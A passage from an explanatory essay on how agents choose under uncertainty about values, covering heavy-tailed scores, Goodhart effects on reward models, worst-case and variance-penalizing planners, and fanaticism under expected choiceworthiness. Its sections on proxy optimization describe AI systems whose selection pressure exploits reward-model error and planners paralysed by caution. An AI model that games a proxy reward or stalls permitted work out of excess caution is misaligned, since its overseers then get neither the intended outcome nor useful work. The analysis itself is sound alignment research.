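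When an option's total exceeds a large number t, the reason is usually that one of its two terms is very large. The chance that the H1 term alone exceeds t is (0.6/t)² = 0.36/t², and the chance that the H2 term alone does is (0.4/t)² = 0.16/t². The chance that both terms exceed t/2 is (1.2/t)² × (0.8/t)², or about 0.92/t⁴, which is far smaller. Among a million options, we should expect about one to have a total above 721. For an option with a total that high, the chance that the smaller term makes up even a tenth of it is less than one in ten thousand.

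The ratio of 0.36 to 0.16 again gives 69 and 31 percent, but these are now the chances that H1 or H2, respectively, supplies nearly all of the winning option's expected value. If H1 does, the winner scores about 1,200 on H1 and is ordinary on H2. If H2 does, the winner scores about 1,800 on H2 and is ordinary on H1. The winner is almost always the option that one hypothesis ranks first, so the agent's action is one-sided in the strict sense. Nearly a third of the time, it follows the hypothesis the agent thinks less likely.

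Rhee (2019) calls the two patterns the conspiracy principle, where a rare event happens because everything contributes, and the catastrophe principle, where a few extremes cause it. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) describes the catastrophe principle from the point of view of someone who sees only the total. If two heavy-tailed quantities have a surprisingly large sum, that person's probability distribution for each quantity has two separate peaks.

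The contrast between normal and heavy-tailed scores is sharper with many hypotheses. Suppose an agent divides its credence equally among a hundred of them. If scores are normally distributed, the best of a million options has an expected score about half a standard deviation above average. It scores below average on about 30 hypotheses, but no single hypothesis accounts for its high expected score. With the heavy-tailed scores, the best option scores about 10,000 on one hypothesis and has ordinary scores on the other 99.

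Some heavy tails give the less likely hypothesis a smaller chance of supplying the extreme score. If the chance of a score above x is e^(−√x), a high total still comes from one extreme score, but H1 supplies that score about 96 percent of the time in a search over a million options, and more often in a wider search. Extreme scores also grow more slowly with the size of the search. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that when the chance of exceeding x falls like e^(−x^θ), the expected reward from picking the best of n options grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). With θ = 1/2, that is roughly 190 for a million options, compared with 1,000 under the 1/x² rule.

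The hypotheses' scores can also have different tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a machine's reward signal made up of true value plus an independent error. They proved that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, selecting for ever higher totals leaves the true value at its ordinary average. If the error's tail instead falls fast enough and the true value has no upper bound, the true value rises without limit. The proofs use only the shapes of the two distributions, so they also hold if the second term is another hypothesis's score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise concludes that the outcome of strong optimization depends on which tail is heavier.

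Weighting a hypothesis's scores by credence rescales them without changing how heavy their tail is. An agent could have 99 percent credence in a hypothesis with normal scores and 1 percent in one whose scores follow the 1/x² rule. Among a million options, the first hypothesis contributes at most about 4.8 to any option's expected value and the second at most about 10, so the second usually determines which option ranks highest, even though most of its scores are between 1 and 3.

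It is hard to say which kind of tail real value hypotheses have. Forethought's case for a fat tail rests partly on a survey about intense experiences. Kwa and colleagues used a *reward model*, a program trained to predict human ratings, to score 16,000 passages written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal, with little sign of heavy tails. But that test covered one reward model and fairly ordinary text, so it tells us little about how a moral theory would rate every possible future. A hypothesis that caps the value of any option cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense, though its scores may follow the same pattern up to the cap.

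### Gains that pay for losses

In the cases so far, the chosen option has been ordinary according to the losing hypothesis. That may already be bad, because on most accounts of value a random city plan or a random arrangement of matter would be far worse than what exists now. But hypotheses can also oppose each other, so that options that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies how a goal fares when someone optimizes an imperfect measure of it. For normal scores, it gives a formula that also applies to H1's share of a high total. If a and b have variances 0.36 and 0.16 and covariance c, that share is (0.36 + c)/(0.52 + 2c). In our example, c is 0.24 times the correlation between the two hypotheses' scores.

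| Correlation | H1's share of a high total | H2's share | Winner's score on H1 | Winner's score on H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| −0.5 | 86% | 14% | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| −0.67 | 100% | 0% | 3.6 | 0 |
| −0.9 | 164% | −64% | 3.9 | −2.3 |
| −1 | 300% | −200% | 4.9 | −4.9 |

The winner becomes worse than average on H2 once the correlation falls below −0.67, which is minus the ratio of the two credences. Even then, the agent compromises a little. At a correlation of −0.9, the winner scores −2.3 on H2, as the table shows, while an agent certain of H1 would pick an option that scores about −4.4. The compromise disappears only at −1, where every gain on one hypothesis is an equal loss on the other.

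Heavy tails remove this moderation, even if every option with an extreme score on H1 is equally bad on H2. With credences of 0.6 in H1 and 0.4 in H2, an option that scores 1,200 on H1 and −1,200 on H2 has an expected score of 240, so the agent prefers it to an option that scores 200 on both. Under MEC, the agent would reject such an extreme option in favour of doing nothing, which scores 0 on both, only if the loss were more than 1.5 times the gain. With ten equally likely hypotheses, an option that scores 1,000 on one and −100 on the other nine has an expected score of 10. The agent therefore prefers it to an option that scores 9 on every hypothesis, despite being 90 percent sure that it is terrible.

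Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case with two scores, where one is heavy-tailed and tends to be high when the other is low. As the total of the two rises, the other score falls toward its minimum of zero. It falls faster when the heavy tail is somewhat lighter, because a high total is then stronger evidence that the other score is low.

This kind of dependence can matter even when the hypotheses aren't opposed. In a case from Kwa and colleagues, the two scores are uncorrelated and neither has a heavy tail. The first score varies widely among options that are middling on the second, and is zero for all the others. A long enough search nearly always picks one of the middling options, so the second score never rises far. Kwa and colleagues also think independence probably fails for real reward models, because the ones they tested looked light-tailed, yet other researchers have seen true quality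 fall under heavy optimization.

### Penalizing disagreement

The main reply is to change how the agent plans. Instead of looking only at an option's average score, as MEC does, a cautious planner can subtract a penalty for the spread:

score(a) = EC(a) − k × SD(a)

Here SD(a) is the credence-weighted standard deviation of the option's scores across hypotheses, and k sets how heavily the agent penalizes disagreement among them. A second rule ignores credence and ranks each option by its lowest score on any hypothesis. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) falls between these two rules and averages an option's scores over the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst tenth.

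In the first section's example, A scored 10 and 0, B scored 0 and 10, and the lowered C scored 4 on both. MEC never chose C. At even credences, A and B each have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so C ranks first once k is above 0.2. C also ranks first under the worst-case rule. But a coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5 on each hypothesis, so a planner that applies either rule to those expected scores will prefer the toss. It will choose C only if it applies the rule to the scores that result after the coin lands.

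The heavy-tailed winner, worth 1,200 on H1 and 2 on H2, has a mean of about 721 and a standard deviation of about 587. Subtracting one standard deviation (k = 1) leaves a score of 134, which still beats an option worth 100 on both hypotheses. Subtracting two (k = 2) gives −453. In general, if one hypothesis with credence p rates an option extremely highly and the others rate it near zero, the penalty outweighs the gain when k exceeds √(p/(1 − p)). This threshold is 1.2 for a credence of 0.6, 3 for a credence of 0.9, and only 0.1 for a credence of 0.01. A moderate penalty can therefore prevent one enormous score from deciding the choice if the hypothesis behind it is improbable, but not if it is probable.

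With k = 2, the penalty makes the planner prefer an option worth 1 on both hypotheses to an option worth 1,200 on one and 2 on the other, even though the second option is worth more on both. The worst-case rule avoids this mistake, since raising an option's scores can never lower its minimum.

In the normal example, the worst-case rule lowers the expected score only slightly. The best of a million options by that rule scores at least 3.1 on both hypotheses, compared with 4.0 and 2.7 under MEC. With the 1/x² scores, the rule picks an option that scores at least about 32 on both, whereas MEC's option scores only about 2 on one of them. But the expected score falls from around 721 to less than a tenth of that.

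### Experiments with cautious planners

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in 2017 in a simulated grid called Lavaland. A designer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, but the test map also has lava, which she never thought of. The robot uses her reward function as evidence about what she wants. A candidate reward function is more probable if it gives a high score to the behaviour that Alice's function produces on the training map. Because that map has no lava, candidates that reward lava fit as well as ones that punish it. The robot samples some candidates and takes the route whose lowest score across them is highest.

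In a second version, two sensors agree about every square during training. On the test map, one sensor classifies lava as a target and the other classifies it as grass. The cautious robot goes to a square that both sensors classify as a target. The other two versions are harder because the robot has no lava detector and must work from 50 numbers describing each square.

The cautious robot stepped on lava less often than one that took Alice's function literally, both when the robots had direct information about terrain and when they worked from the raw numbers. All methods did much worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes classified lava as a target. These results support treating a stated reward as evidence, but they don't show how much the caution itself helped, because the literal robot had no uncertainty and the test did not include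 a robot that shared the cautious robot's beliefs but maximized average reward.

The same problem affects the method in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* by Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021). They trained a simulated ground vehicle on drives that included no mud. In two of three test scenarios, the vehicle avoided mud completely, while one using an ordinary learner spent 17 percent of its route in mud in the first and 90 percent in the second. In the first, the detour made the path 63 percent longer. The method was meant to assign the lowest possible value to any terrain whose uncertainty passed a threshold. With the settings they used, uncertainty about mud was 0.98 and the threshold was 0.99, so the vehicle used the average value, which was low enough to keep it out of the mud in those two scenarios. In the version with no prior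 preference among terrains, lowering the threshold to 0.95 gave grass and mud the same minimum value, so the vehicle would have had no reason to prefer either.

A robot can act differently on the same beliefs depending on how heavily it penalizes uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduced QVIRL, a method for inferring a distribution over reward functions from an expert's behaviour. In one example, a robot knows the value of every square in a small grid except one, which lies on the shortest path to the goal from one corner. It watches a single demonstration that doesn't settle whether crossing this square is worthwhile. Under the average reward, crossing is worth 8.0 and going round is worth 5.2, so the robot crosses. When it subtracts two standard deviations, crossing is worth only 2.7 and the robot goes round. These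 figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.65, so subtracting just one would leave crossing worth about 5.35, and the robot would still cross if the value of going round stayed at 5.2.

Bajgar and colleagues also ran a larger test on 100 random grids, comparing maximizing the average with maximizing the worst-tenth CVaR. The table covers three ways of forming beliefs. ValueWalk slowly samples from the correct distribution, and QVIRL approximates it. AVRIL is an older approximation that was badly overconfident, and its 90 percent intervals contained the true reward of a square only 52 percent of the time. A random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. The average and worst-tenth results are calculated over the ValueWalk distribution, so they can exceed 100.

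| Beliefs | Policy | True reward | Average | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | Cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | Cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | Cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With correct beliefs, caution raised results in the worst tenth by about 2 points and lowered the average by about 4. With QVIRL, it lowered the average by about 17 points, and the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. It helped greatly with AVRIL, whose beliefs were poor. The rewards in these grids came from normal distributions, where averaging already tends to produce compromises, so the modest benefit is weak evidence of what caution would do with heavy-tailed scores.

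Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, also compared cautious and ordinary planners that shared the same beliefs. The cautious planners scored routes either by the worst case among 10 or 100 sampled reward functions, or by the mean reward minus 1 or 100 times the variance. The smaller variance penalty performed best. The cautious planner's routes were more predictable, but they earned much less reward than the ordinary planner's while the robot was still uncertain. This shortfall disappeared only when the robot had nearly learned the true reward.

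### Where zero lies

Adding 100 to every score on H2 doesn't change which options H2 prefers or by how much. It doesn't change MEC's ranking either, since every option's expected score rises by the same amount. But it can change what a cautious planner does. A, B and the lowered C now score (10, 100), (0, 110) and (4, 104). Each option's lowest score comes from H1, so the worst-case rule selects A, as an agent certain of H1 would. At even credences, the spread penalty with k = 1 also selects A. Both rules are meant to prevent one-sided action, but here they produce it because of where H2's scale puts its zero.

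Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem in robots, where the zero point often depends on how a programmer encoded the features of each square. If the encoding gives one action zeros on every feature, that action scores 0 under every candidate reward function. The worst-case planner then picks it unless the alternative scores higher under all of them. Measuring every score against a common reference point fixes this.

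The experimenters tried three ways to put the candidate reward functions on a common scale. The first fixes the value of the starting position at zero, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. The second fixes the value of the training map's average conditions at zero, which makes the robot try to reproduce what it did there. The third compares each score with the total reward available under that candidate. The training-map reference worked best, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps, and the experimenters expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

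Choosing a reference point for value hypotheses is partly a moral decision. If every hypothesis assigns zero to the present state of the world, a worst-case planner will make a change only if every hypothesis in its set rates the change as an improvement. Someone who thinks the present state is terrible could reasonably object to giving it that protection.

### When some hypothesis condemns everything

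An agent with enough hypotheses will usually have one that rates every action very badly. Suppose one of them scores every action at −1,000 and doing nothing at 0. The worst-case planner then does nothing, however unlikely that hypothesis is. If doing nothing also scores −1,000, every option has the same worst case, and the rule cannot rank even curing a disease above spreading it. If the scores vary slightly, for example between −1,000 and −1,001, this hypothesis alone determines every decision. The worst-case rule is therefore also fanatical, as the section on rescaling shows.

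Robots that sample their hypotheses seem to avoid this, but only by chance. A reward function with 1 percent credence has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 10 and a 63 percent chance in a sample of 100, so the sample size partly determines how many unlikely reward functions can block an action.

The worst-case rule can lead to paralysis even if no hypothesis is hostile. With the 1/x² scores and two hypotheses, it could find an option that scores 32 on both. With ten independent hypotheses, the best guaranteed score among a million options is about 2. With a hundred, it is about 1.07, barely above the lowest possible score of 1.

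Liampas uses the phrase "blindness to success" for robots that stay near the start because everywhere else is uncertain. He adds that a large enough variance penalty could make a robot choose a harmful action with certain effects over a useful one of uncertain value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason. These drawbacks are easiest to accept when a safe and fairly good option exists, like the path around the unknown square.

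### Hypotheses missing from the set

A cautious planner reacts only to disagreement among the hypotheses it considers. If they all rate an option highly, the spread is small and the worst case looks good, even if an omitted hypothesis would rate the option badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method can't be expected to work unless the robot gives some credence to a reasonable approximation of the true reward function. Their example is a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values and scores each square by a weighted sum of the three. Probably no such sum describes what Alice wants, so considering every possible weighting would not help. Ellis and colleagues' vehicle likewise needed a mud detector before it could represent uncertainty about mud.

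In the Lavaland versions with a classifier, uncertainty can be lost before planning starts. Once the classifier has labelled a patch of lava as a target, every candidate reward function that rewards targets will also reward that patch. Because the candidates agree about the patch, the planner won't treat it as risky.

A wider search makes omissions from the hypotheses more dangerous. Among a million options, the planner looks for ones that all its hypotheses rate highly, and the search does not protect anything those hypotheses leave out. Some of the high ratings may also be mistakes, which the section on the optimizer's curse covers.

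Another approach is to limit how well the agent can optimize. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a stand-in for the true reward will cause a catastrophe unless the stand-in contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also shows that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some stand-in can improve on present performance, however little information is available. In the heavy-tailed example, searching a thousand options instead of a million lowers the typical best total from 721 to about 23, so a high score on one hypothesis is much less able to outweigh a loss on another. Nobody has to list the dangerous hypothesis in advance, but the agent also forgoes any extreme option that would have been good.

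## Unlikely hypotheses that claim very high stakes

An agent that searches a million options may follow an unlikely hypothesis because one option scores extremely well on it. The same can happen with only three options if the stakes are far higher under the unlikely hypothesis than under its rivals. Suppose we take the running example with C at 8, multiply every H2 score by 100, and give the agent 5 percent credence in H2.

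| Option | Score on H1 | Score on H2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| B | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| C | 8 | 800 | 47.6 |

The agent chooses B, as someone certain of H2 would, although it is 95 percent sure that B is worthless. With the original scores, it would have chosen A. As the multiplier rises from 1, the agent switches from A to the hedge, C, at 4.75, and then from C to B at 76.

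### Stakes and fanaticism

The switch from A to C looks reasonable. With a multiplier of 10, an agent that chooses C loses 2 points on the hypothesis it believes and gains 80 on one it can't rule out. Makins compares this to wearing a seat belt on a journey you expect to finish safely. MacAskill and colleagues add a case from physics. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would start a fusion reaction in the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. It would have been absurd to respond by treating the planet's destruction as less important, and MacAskill and colleagues think it equally wrong to shrink the stakes of a moral theory because they are inconvenient.

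*Fanaticism* goes further than this. A rule is fanatical if a hypothesis of arbitrarily low credence can decide a choice, provided its stakes are large enough. More exactly, take any credence p above zero and any loss L on all the other hypotheses. A fanatical rule will accept that loss in return for some finite gain G on the hypothesis with credence p. Under MEC, the agent accepts the loss whenever

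p × G > (1 − p) × L

so any G above L × (1 − p)/p will do. For a loss of 10 and a credence of one in a billion, a gain of 10 billion is enough. MEC is therefore fanatical unless something limits the scores. It also lets a tiny credence that an option is terrible outweigh any fixed benefit on the other hypotheses. A single choice doesn't show that a rule is fanatical, because someone could choose B at 5 percent credence and still refuse, whatever the stakes, to act on a credence of one in a billion.

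MacAskill and colleagues credit Jacob Ross with first raising the problem, in his 2006 paper *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism*. Ross used "fanaticism" for finite stakes and "ultrafanaticism" for infinite ones, whereas MacAskill and colleagues call the finite problem "swamping" and the infinite one "fanaticism". Makins describes swamping and sensitivity to stakes as two sides of the same coin, and under MEC they are, since both come from multiplying credence by choiceworthiness.

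In Baker's example, a moderate theory scores two options 10 and 5, and a fanatical theory scores them 5 and 1,000,000. The agent's credence in the fanatical theory is 0.00001, so the expected scores are about 10 and 15. MEC therefore selects the second option, even though the agent is 99.999 percent sure it is the worse one.

Less contrived theories can have the same effect, as Greaves and Ord found with the total view. MacAskill and colleagues compare total utilitarianism with a view that counts only people who already exist. Under the natural exchange rate, both views give the same value to benefiting a present person. There were 7 billion people when MacAskill and colleagues wrote, and they put the expected number of future people at tens of trillions or more. Suppose an agent must choose between a benefit for each present person and an equal benefit for each of 10 trillion future people.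 MEC favours benefiting the future people if the agent's credence in total utilitarianism is above 0.07 percent.

### Infinite stakes

In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99 percent credence in utilitarianism, on which lying scores 9.99 and staying silent scores 0, and 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. The obvious way to represent an absolute prohibition is to score lying at minus infinity. Any credence above zero times minus infinity is minus infinity, so under MEC Doug should let the ten people die.

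Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting them die is infinitely wrong, so silence has an expected score of minus infinity too. If one theory makes an option infinitely wrong and another makes it infinitely right, its expected score contains ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Every option anyone faces probably has this problem. MEC then recommends nothing, a result known as infinitarian paralysis. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this "simply breaks MEC".

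Ross suggested that the mistake might be giving such theories any real credence. MacAskill and colleagues disagree. On the standard understanding, someone with zero credence in absolutism is certain that no evidence could ever change her mind. Yet she can easily imagine evidence that should, such as all her intellectual peers accepting absolutism after long reflection. An infinitesimal credence, smaller than every positive real number, seems nearly as overconfident, given that Kant apparently held the view.

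Another repair ranks options by their chance of being infinitely good minus their chance of being infinitely bad. Baker objects that this rule ignores everything finite. It ranks an option with a tiny net chance of infinite value, and otherwise enormous suffering, above a guaranteed astronomical finite good. A more technical repair uses surreal numbers, in which an infinite quantity ω obeys ordinary arithmetic, so that ω − ω is 0 and half of ω is less than ω. This ends the paralysis, but a millionth of ω still exceeds every finite number, so theories with infinite stakes still outweigh those with finite stakes.

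MacAskill and colleagues suggest that absolutism might only rank options, with no fact about how much worse lying is. A voting rule could then combine it with other theories. Alternatively, they suggest, utilitarianism and absolutism might agree about the importance of a lie rather than the importance of a life. Saving lives would then be infinitely more important on utilitarianism than on absolutism. On their figures, lying is 99 units better than not lying on this version of utilitarianism and 1 unit worse on absolutism, and the units are the same infinitely weighty ones in both cases. Under MEC, Doug should then lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is more than 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

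That gives the intuitive answer, but strangely, ordinary utilitarianism doesn't affect the result, even though Doug has nearly all his credence in it. A second infinite-stakes theory, in which he may have little more than 0.01% credence, has outweighed the first.

### Copies with multiplied stakes

Finite stakes also cause problems, even if each theory seems moderate in itself. MacAskill and colleagues hold that choiceworthiness has a universal scale, independent of any theory. If they are right, doubling all of a theory's scores produces a different theory that ranks options the same way but has twice the stakes. They call this new theory an *amplified* version of the original. Every theory has an amplified version for each multiplier above 1, including a million and a trillion.

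The main example is Sophie, who used to think that her family's welfare mattered more than strangers' and now thinks that everyone's matters equally. She might have decided that family ties add no value, so her family matters less than she had thought, or that she has a morally important relationship with everyone, so strangers matter more. Both views rank her options the same way, but the second has higher stakes.

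Baker argues that we have almost no way to tell a theory from its amplified versions. Philosophers usually judge theories by their verdicts about cases, by how well they explain those verdicts, and by general virtues such as simplicity. Amplified versions do about equally well on all of these, so we have only raw intuition to go on. This may be slightly too strong, since Sophie's two views explain the value of strangers differently. MacAskill and colleagues think that her reasons for changing her mind should affect which view she finds more credible. She should favour the first if she wanted a simpler theory, and the second if it seemed arbitrary to her whom she happens to be related to. But it is hard to imagine similar reasons for preferring a millionfold multiplier to a billionfold one.

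The distortion from the copies depends on how quickly credence falls as the multiplier rises. Suppose an agent spreads 1 percent credence over copies of one theory with multipliers of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If each copy gets half the credence of the one before, the credences are 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent, 0.125 percent and so on. Multiplying credence by stakes then gives every copy a weight of 0.5 percent, so the total grows without limit as copies are added. The theory outweighs any rival of finite weight, even though no single copy has infinite stakes. If each copy instead gets a quarter of the credence of the one before, the total weight is only 1.5 percent, which is one and a half times what the theory would have without copies.

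The rival theories also have copies. If the agent spreads its credence over those copies in the same proportions and the totals are finite, all the theories gain weight by the same factor and the choice under MEC doesn't change. If the totals are infinite, the comparison is again ∞ − ∞.

MacAskill and colleagues expect intuition to supply sensible credences. They think a version of prioritarianism that values a year of healthy life about as much as utilitarianism does deserves far more credence than one that values it a million times as much. That seems right, but it covers only part of the range of possible stakes. The total expected value stays finite only if credence keeps falling faster than stakes rise, however high the stakes get, and the evidence for a theory gives no reason to expect that.

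### A difficulty shared with ordinary risk

MacAskill and colleagues' main defence is that fanaticism isn't unique to moral uncertainty. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises to create an astronomical amount of value if his victim hands over her wallet. If she maximizes expected value, she must agree unless she thinks he is so unlikely to keep the promise that its expected value is less than that of keeping her wallet. They say that whatever solves this problem will probably also solve fanaticism under moral uncertainty.

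Baker doubts that the solutions carry over. One difference is that the mugger's story does much worse than its rivals by ordinary standards of evidence, while an amplified theory does about as well as the original. Another is where the stakes come from. In standard decision theory, they reflect what the agent herself wants. If she won't risk everything for a tiny chance of heaven, she doesn't want heaven infinitely much, and her refusal isn't irrational by the theory's standards. MEC takes the stakes from moral theories, so her reluctance doesn't lower them.

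Makins would remove the second difference. He replaces an option's choiceworthiness on a theory with how strongly the agent would want the option, supposing the theory is true. A person can care about morality without caring in proportion to every stake a theory assigns, so an outlandish theory would dominate only for someone with equally extreme desires. Agents would still be sensitive to stakes, but the problem would no longer arise for all of them.

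The proposal lets someone escape a demanding theory by caring less about it. Makins accepts that such a person might deserve moral criticism, and claims only that she would not be irrational, in the sense of choosing poor means to her ends. The proposal does little for someone who wants to do whatever is right, however much it matters, because her desires would follow the theories' scores and she would end up following MEC again.

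### Limits on value

Capping the scores would prevent a sufficiently unlikely hypothesis from determining the choice. But some hypotheses, such as total utilitarianism, have no cap. Baker quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who points out that one can always imagine a choice that helps more orphans, whose wellbeing matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. A capped version of utilitarianism is a different theory, so an agent with any credence left in the uncapped version still faces unlimited stakes.

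The agent could leave the theories alone and cap her response to them. In Baker's example, she replaces each score x with

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100)

and maximizes the expected value of U. The function tanh traces an S-shaped curve. Here it leaves small scores almost unchanged and levels off so that no score counts for more than 100, however large it is. In Baker's two-theory case, 10 becomes 9.97, 5 stays at about 5, and 1,000,000 becomes 100. The first option now has an expected value of 9.97 and the second only 5, so the fanatical theory loses.

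In the example at the start of this section, the curve turns the scores of 800 and 1,000 into almost exactly 100 each. At 5 percent credence in H2, the expected values are then about 9.5 for A, 5 for B and 12.6 for C, so the agent chooses C, the hedge. It would still choose C with any larger multiplier. Below about 2 percent credence in H2, it chooses A, however high the stakes on H2.

The cap also hides differences that seem important. Baker imagines an agent with 0.49 credence in a theory on which the first of two options scores 100,000 and the second 0, and 0.51 credence in a theory on which the first scores 0 and the second 10,000. The credences are nearly equal and ten times as much is at stake on the first theory, so the first option looks clearly better. But the curve turns both large scores into 100, so the options' expected scores are 49 and 51, and the agent chooses the second.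 A higher cap would fix this case, though the same problem would arise with larger scores.

### Risk aversion

The curve is one way to represent risk aversion. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory instead leaves the scores unchanged and adjusts the probabilities. It starts from an option's worst score and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², a fair coin toss between 10 and 0 is worth only 2.5.

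Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the fanatical option in Baker's two-theory case is worth 5 + 0.00001² × 999,995, or about 5.0001, and the other is worth almost 10. The fanatical option loses again, but only because the stakes are too small. Under MEC, it wins once it scores more than 500,000 on the fanatical theory, while under Buchak's rule it must score more than about 50 billion. This higher threshold is a weak defence if every theory has amplified versions without limit.

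Risk aversion makes the problem worse when the unlikely theory implies a large loss. Suppose an option scores 10 on the moderate theory and −1,000,000 on a theory with credence 0.00001. Its expected score is about 0, so MEC prefers it to an option that scores −5 on both. Its risk-weighted value is about −10, so a risk-averse agent takes the certain −5. Baker notes that an agent has to be risk-seeking about losses to resist a tiny credence in terrible wrongdoing. The tanh curve is also risk-seeking about losses, since it flattens out at −100.

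A rule that treats small enough probabilities as zero would prevent fanaticism. Baker lists objections that others have raised to every such rule. In one, Yoaav Isaacs describes a lottery that carries a tiny probability of doom and otherwise pays a penny. An agent that ignores tiny probabilities treats this lottery as a free penny. Such rules can also lead an agent to accept a series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off, or to prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

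### Dropping hypotheses known to be false

Under *knowledge-first decision theory*, an agent may ignore possibilities it knows to be false, even if it gives them some credence. Most people would say they know that the mugger has no godlike powers. If they could also know that every theory with enormous stakes is false, they could ignore those theories when applying MEC.

Baker replies that we don't know this. Serious philosophers have defended absolute prohibitions. Total utilitarianism, which may make enormous numbers of future people count, could also be true for all anyone knows. He also thinks we can't know that every fanatical amplification is false, and uses an example from the theory of knowledge to explain why. Someone who glances at a hall containing exactly fifty people and judges that it holds at least fifty is right, but she doesn't know it, because she would have made the same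 judgement with forty-nine. Similarly, suppose a theory becomes fanatical at a multiplier of exactly k. Someone who rejects the version at k as too extreme would also have rejected the version just below k, for the same reason, and might have been wrong, so she doesn't know that the version at k is false.

The hall argument shows only that nobody can know that a version right at the boundary is false. A person looking at fifty people in a hall can't be sure about the fiftieth, but she can still know that there are more than ten. Similarly, someone might know that a theory amplified by a factor of 10³⁰ is false without being able to say where her knowledge ends. To rule this out, Baker needs the earlier argument that evidence barely distinguishes between amplifications. His point about absolutism and total utilitarianism doesn't depend on either argument.

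### Doubt about the decision rule

An agent who is unsure about morality should probably also be unsure how to act under moral uncertainty. In Baker's two-theory case, MEC assigns about 10 to the first option and 15 to the second, while the tanh rule assigns 9.97 and 5. If the agent averages these figures, weighted by its credence in each rule, it takes the second option when its credence in MEC is above about 50 percent. This averaging assumes that a point is worth the same under both rules.

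If the fanatical theory's score is a billion instead of a million, MEC assigns 10,005 to the second option, while the capped rule still assigns about 5. A credence of only 0.05 percent in MEC is then enough to favor the second option. With an infinite score, any credence above zero is enough. Someone nearly certain that scores should be capped would therefore still act fanatically because of her small remaining doubt.

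Baker doesn't endorse this kind of averaging, and says there is no accepted theory yet for choosing between decision rules. But he argues that anyone who follows the capped rule in such a case has to explain why she may ignore a rule on which far more is at stake. One possible explanation is that agents should follow the correct decision theory whether or not they know which it is, with no further rule for those who are unsure. That would stop the regress, but anyone who accepts it has to explain why uncertainty about decision theory should not affect what one ought to do if uncertainty about morality does. Baker leaves that question open.

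### The case for accepting fanaticism

Ross was willing to consider accepting the conclusion, however counterintuitive. Baker says that accepting it would make the study of high-stakes theories a top priority, and would lead people from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism in search of theories with ever larger infinities. He counts this against MEC, since My Favourite Theory and bargaining between hypotheses don't have such implications. Rescaling the hypotheses also avoids them, but it ignores real differences in stakes.

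The strongest argument for fanaticism is that rejecting it has worse consequences. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Francis's *Summary* of the paper illustrates timidity with a person who stays at home without toilet paper for fear of being run over on the way to the shops, and recklessness with a person who borrows from a loan shark to pay for a party celebrating a lottery win that hasn't happened yet.

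A series of trades shows why there is no fourth possibility. An agent starts with a certain score of 10. It can exchange this for a 99 percent chance of 100, then for a 98.01 percent chance of 1,000, and so on. Each trade multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the possible score by ten, or by much more if necessary. After a thousand trades the agent has about one chance in 23,000 of an enormous score, and after two thousand, about one chance in 500 million. If every trade is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain 10. An agent that rejects this conclusion but keeps transitivity must refuse a trade somewhere, however large the reward for a 1 percent cut in its chances.

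The tanh curve shows how strange such a refusal can be. A guaranteed score of 300 is worth about 99.5 on the curve, and no score is worth more than 100. So the agent would keep its 300 rather than accept a 99 percent chance of any higher score, even one larger than the number of atoms in the universe, with a 1 percent chance of 0. The probabilities in this argument can be credences in value hypotheses, and Beckstead and Thomas discuss what recklessness and timidity mean for that kind of uncertainty.

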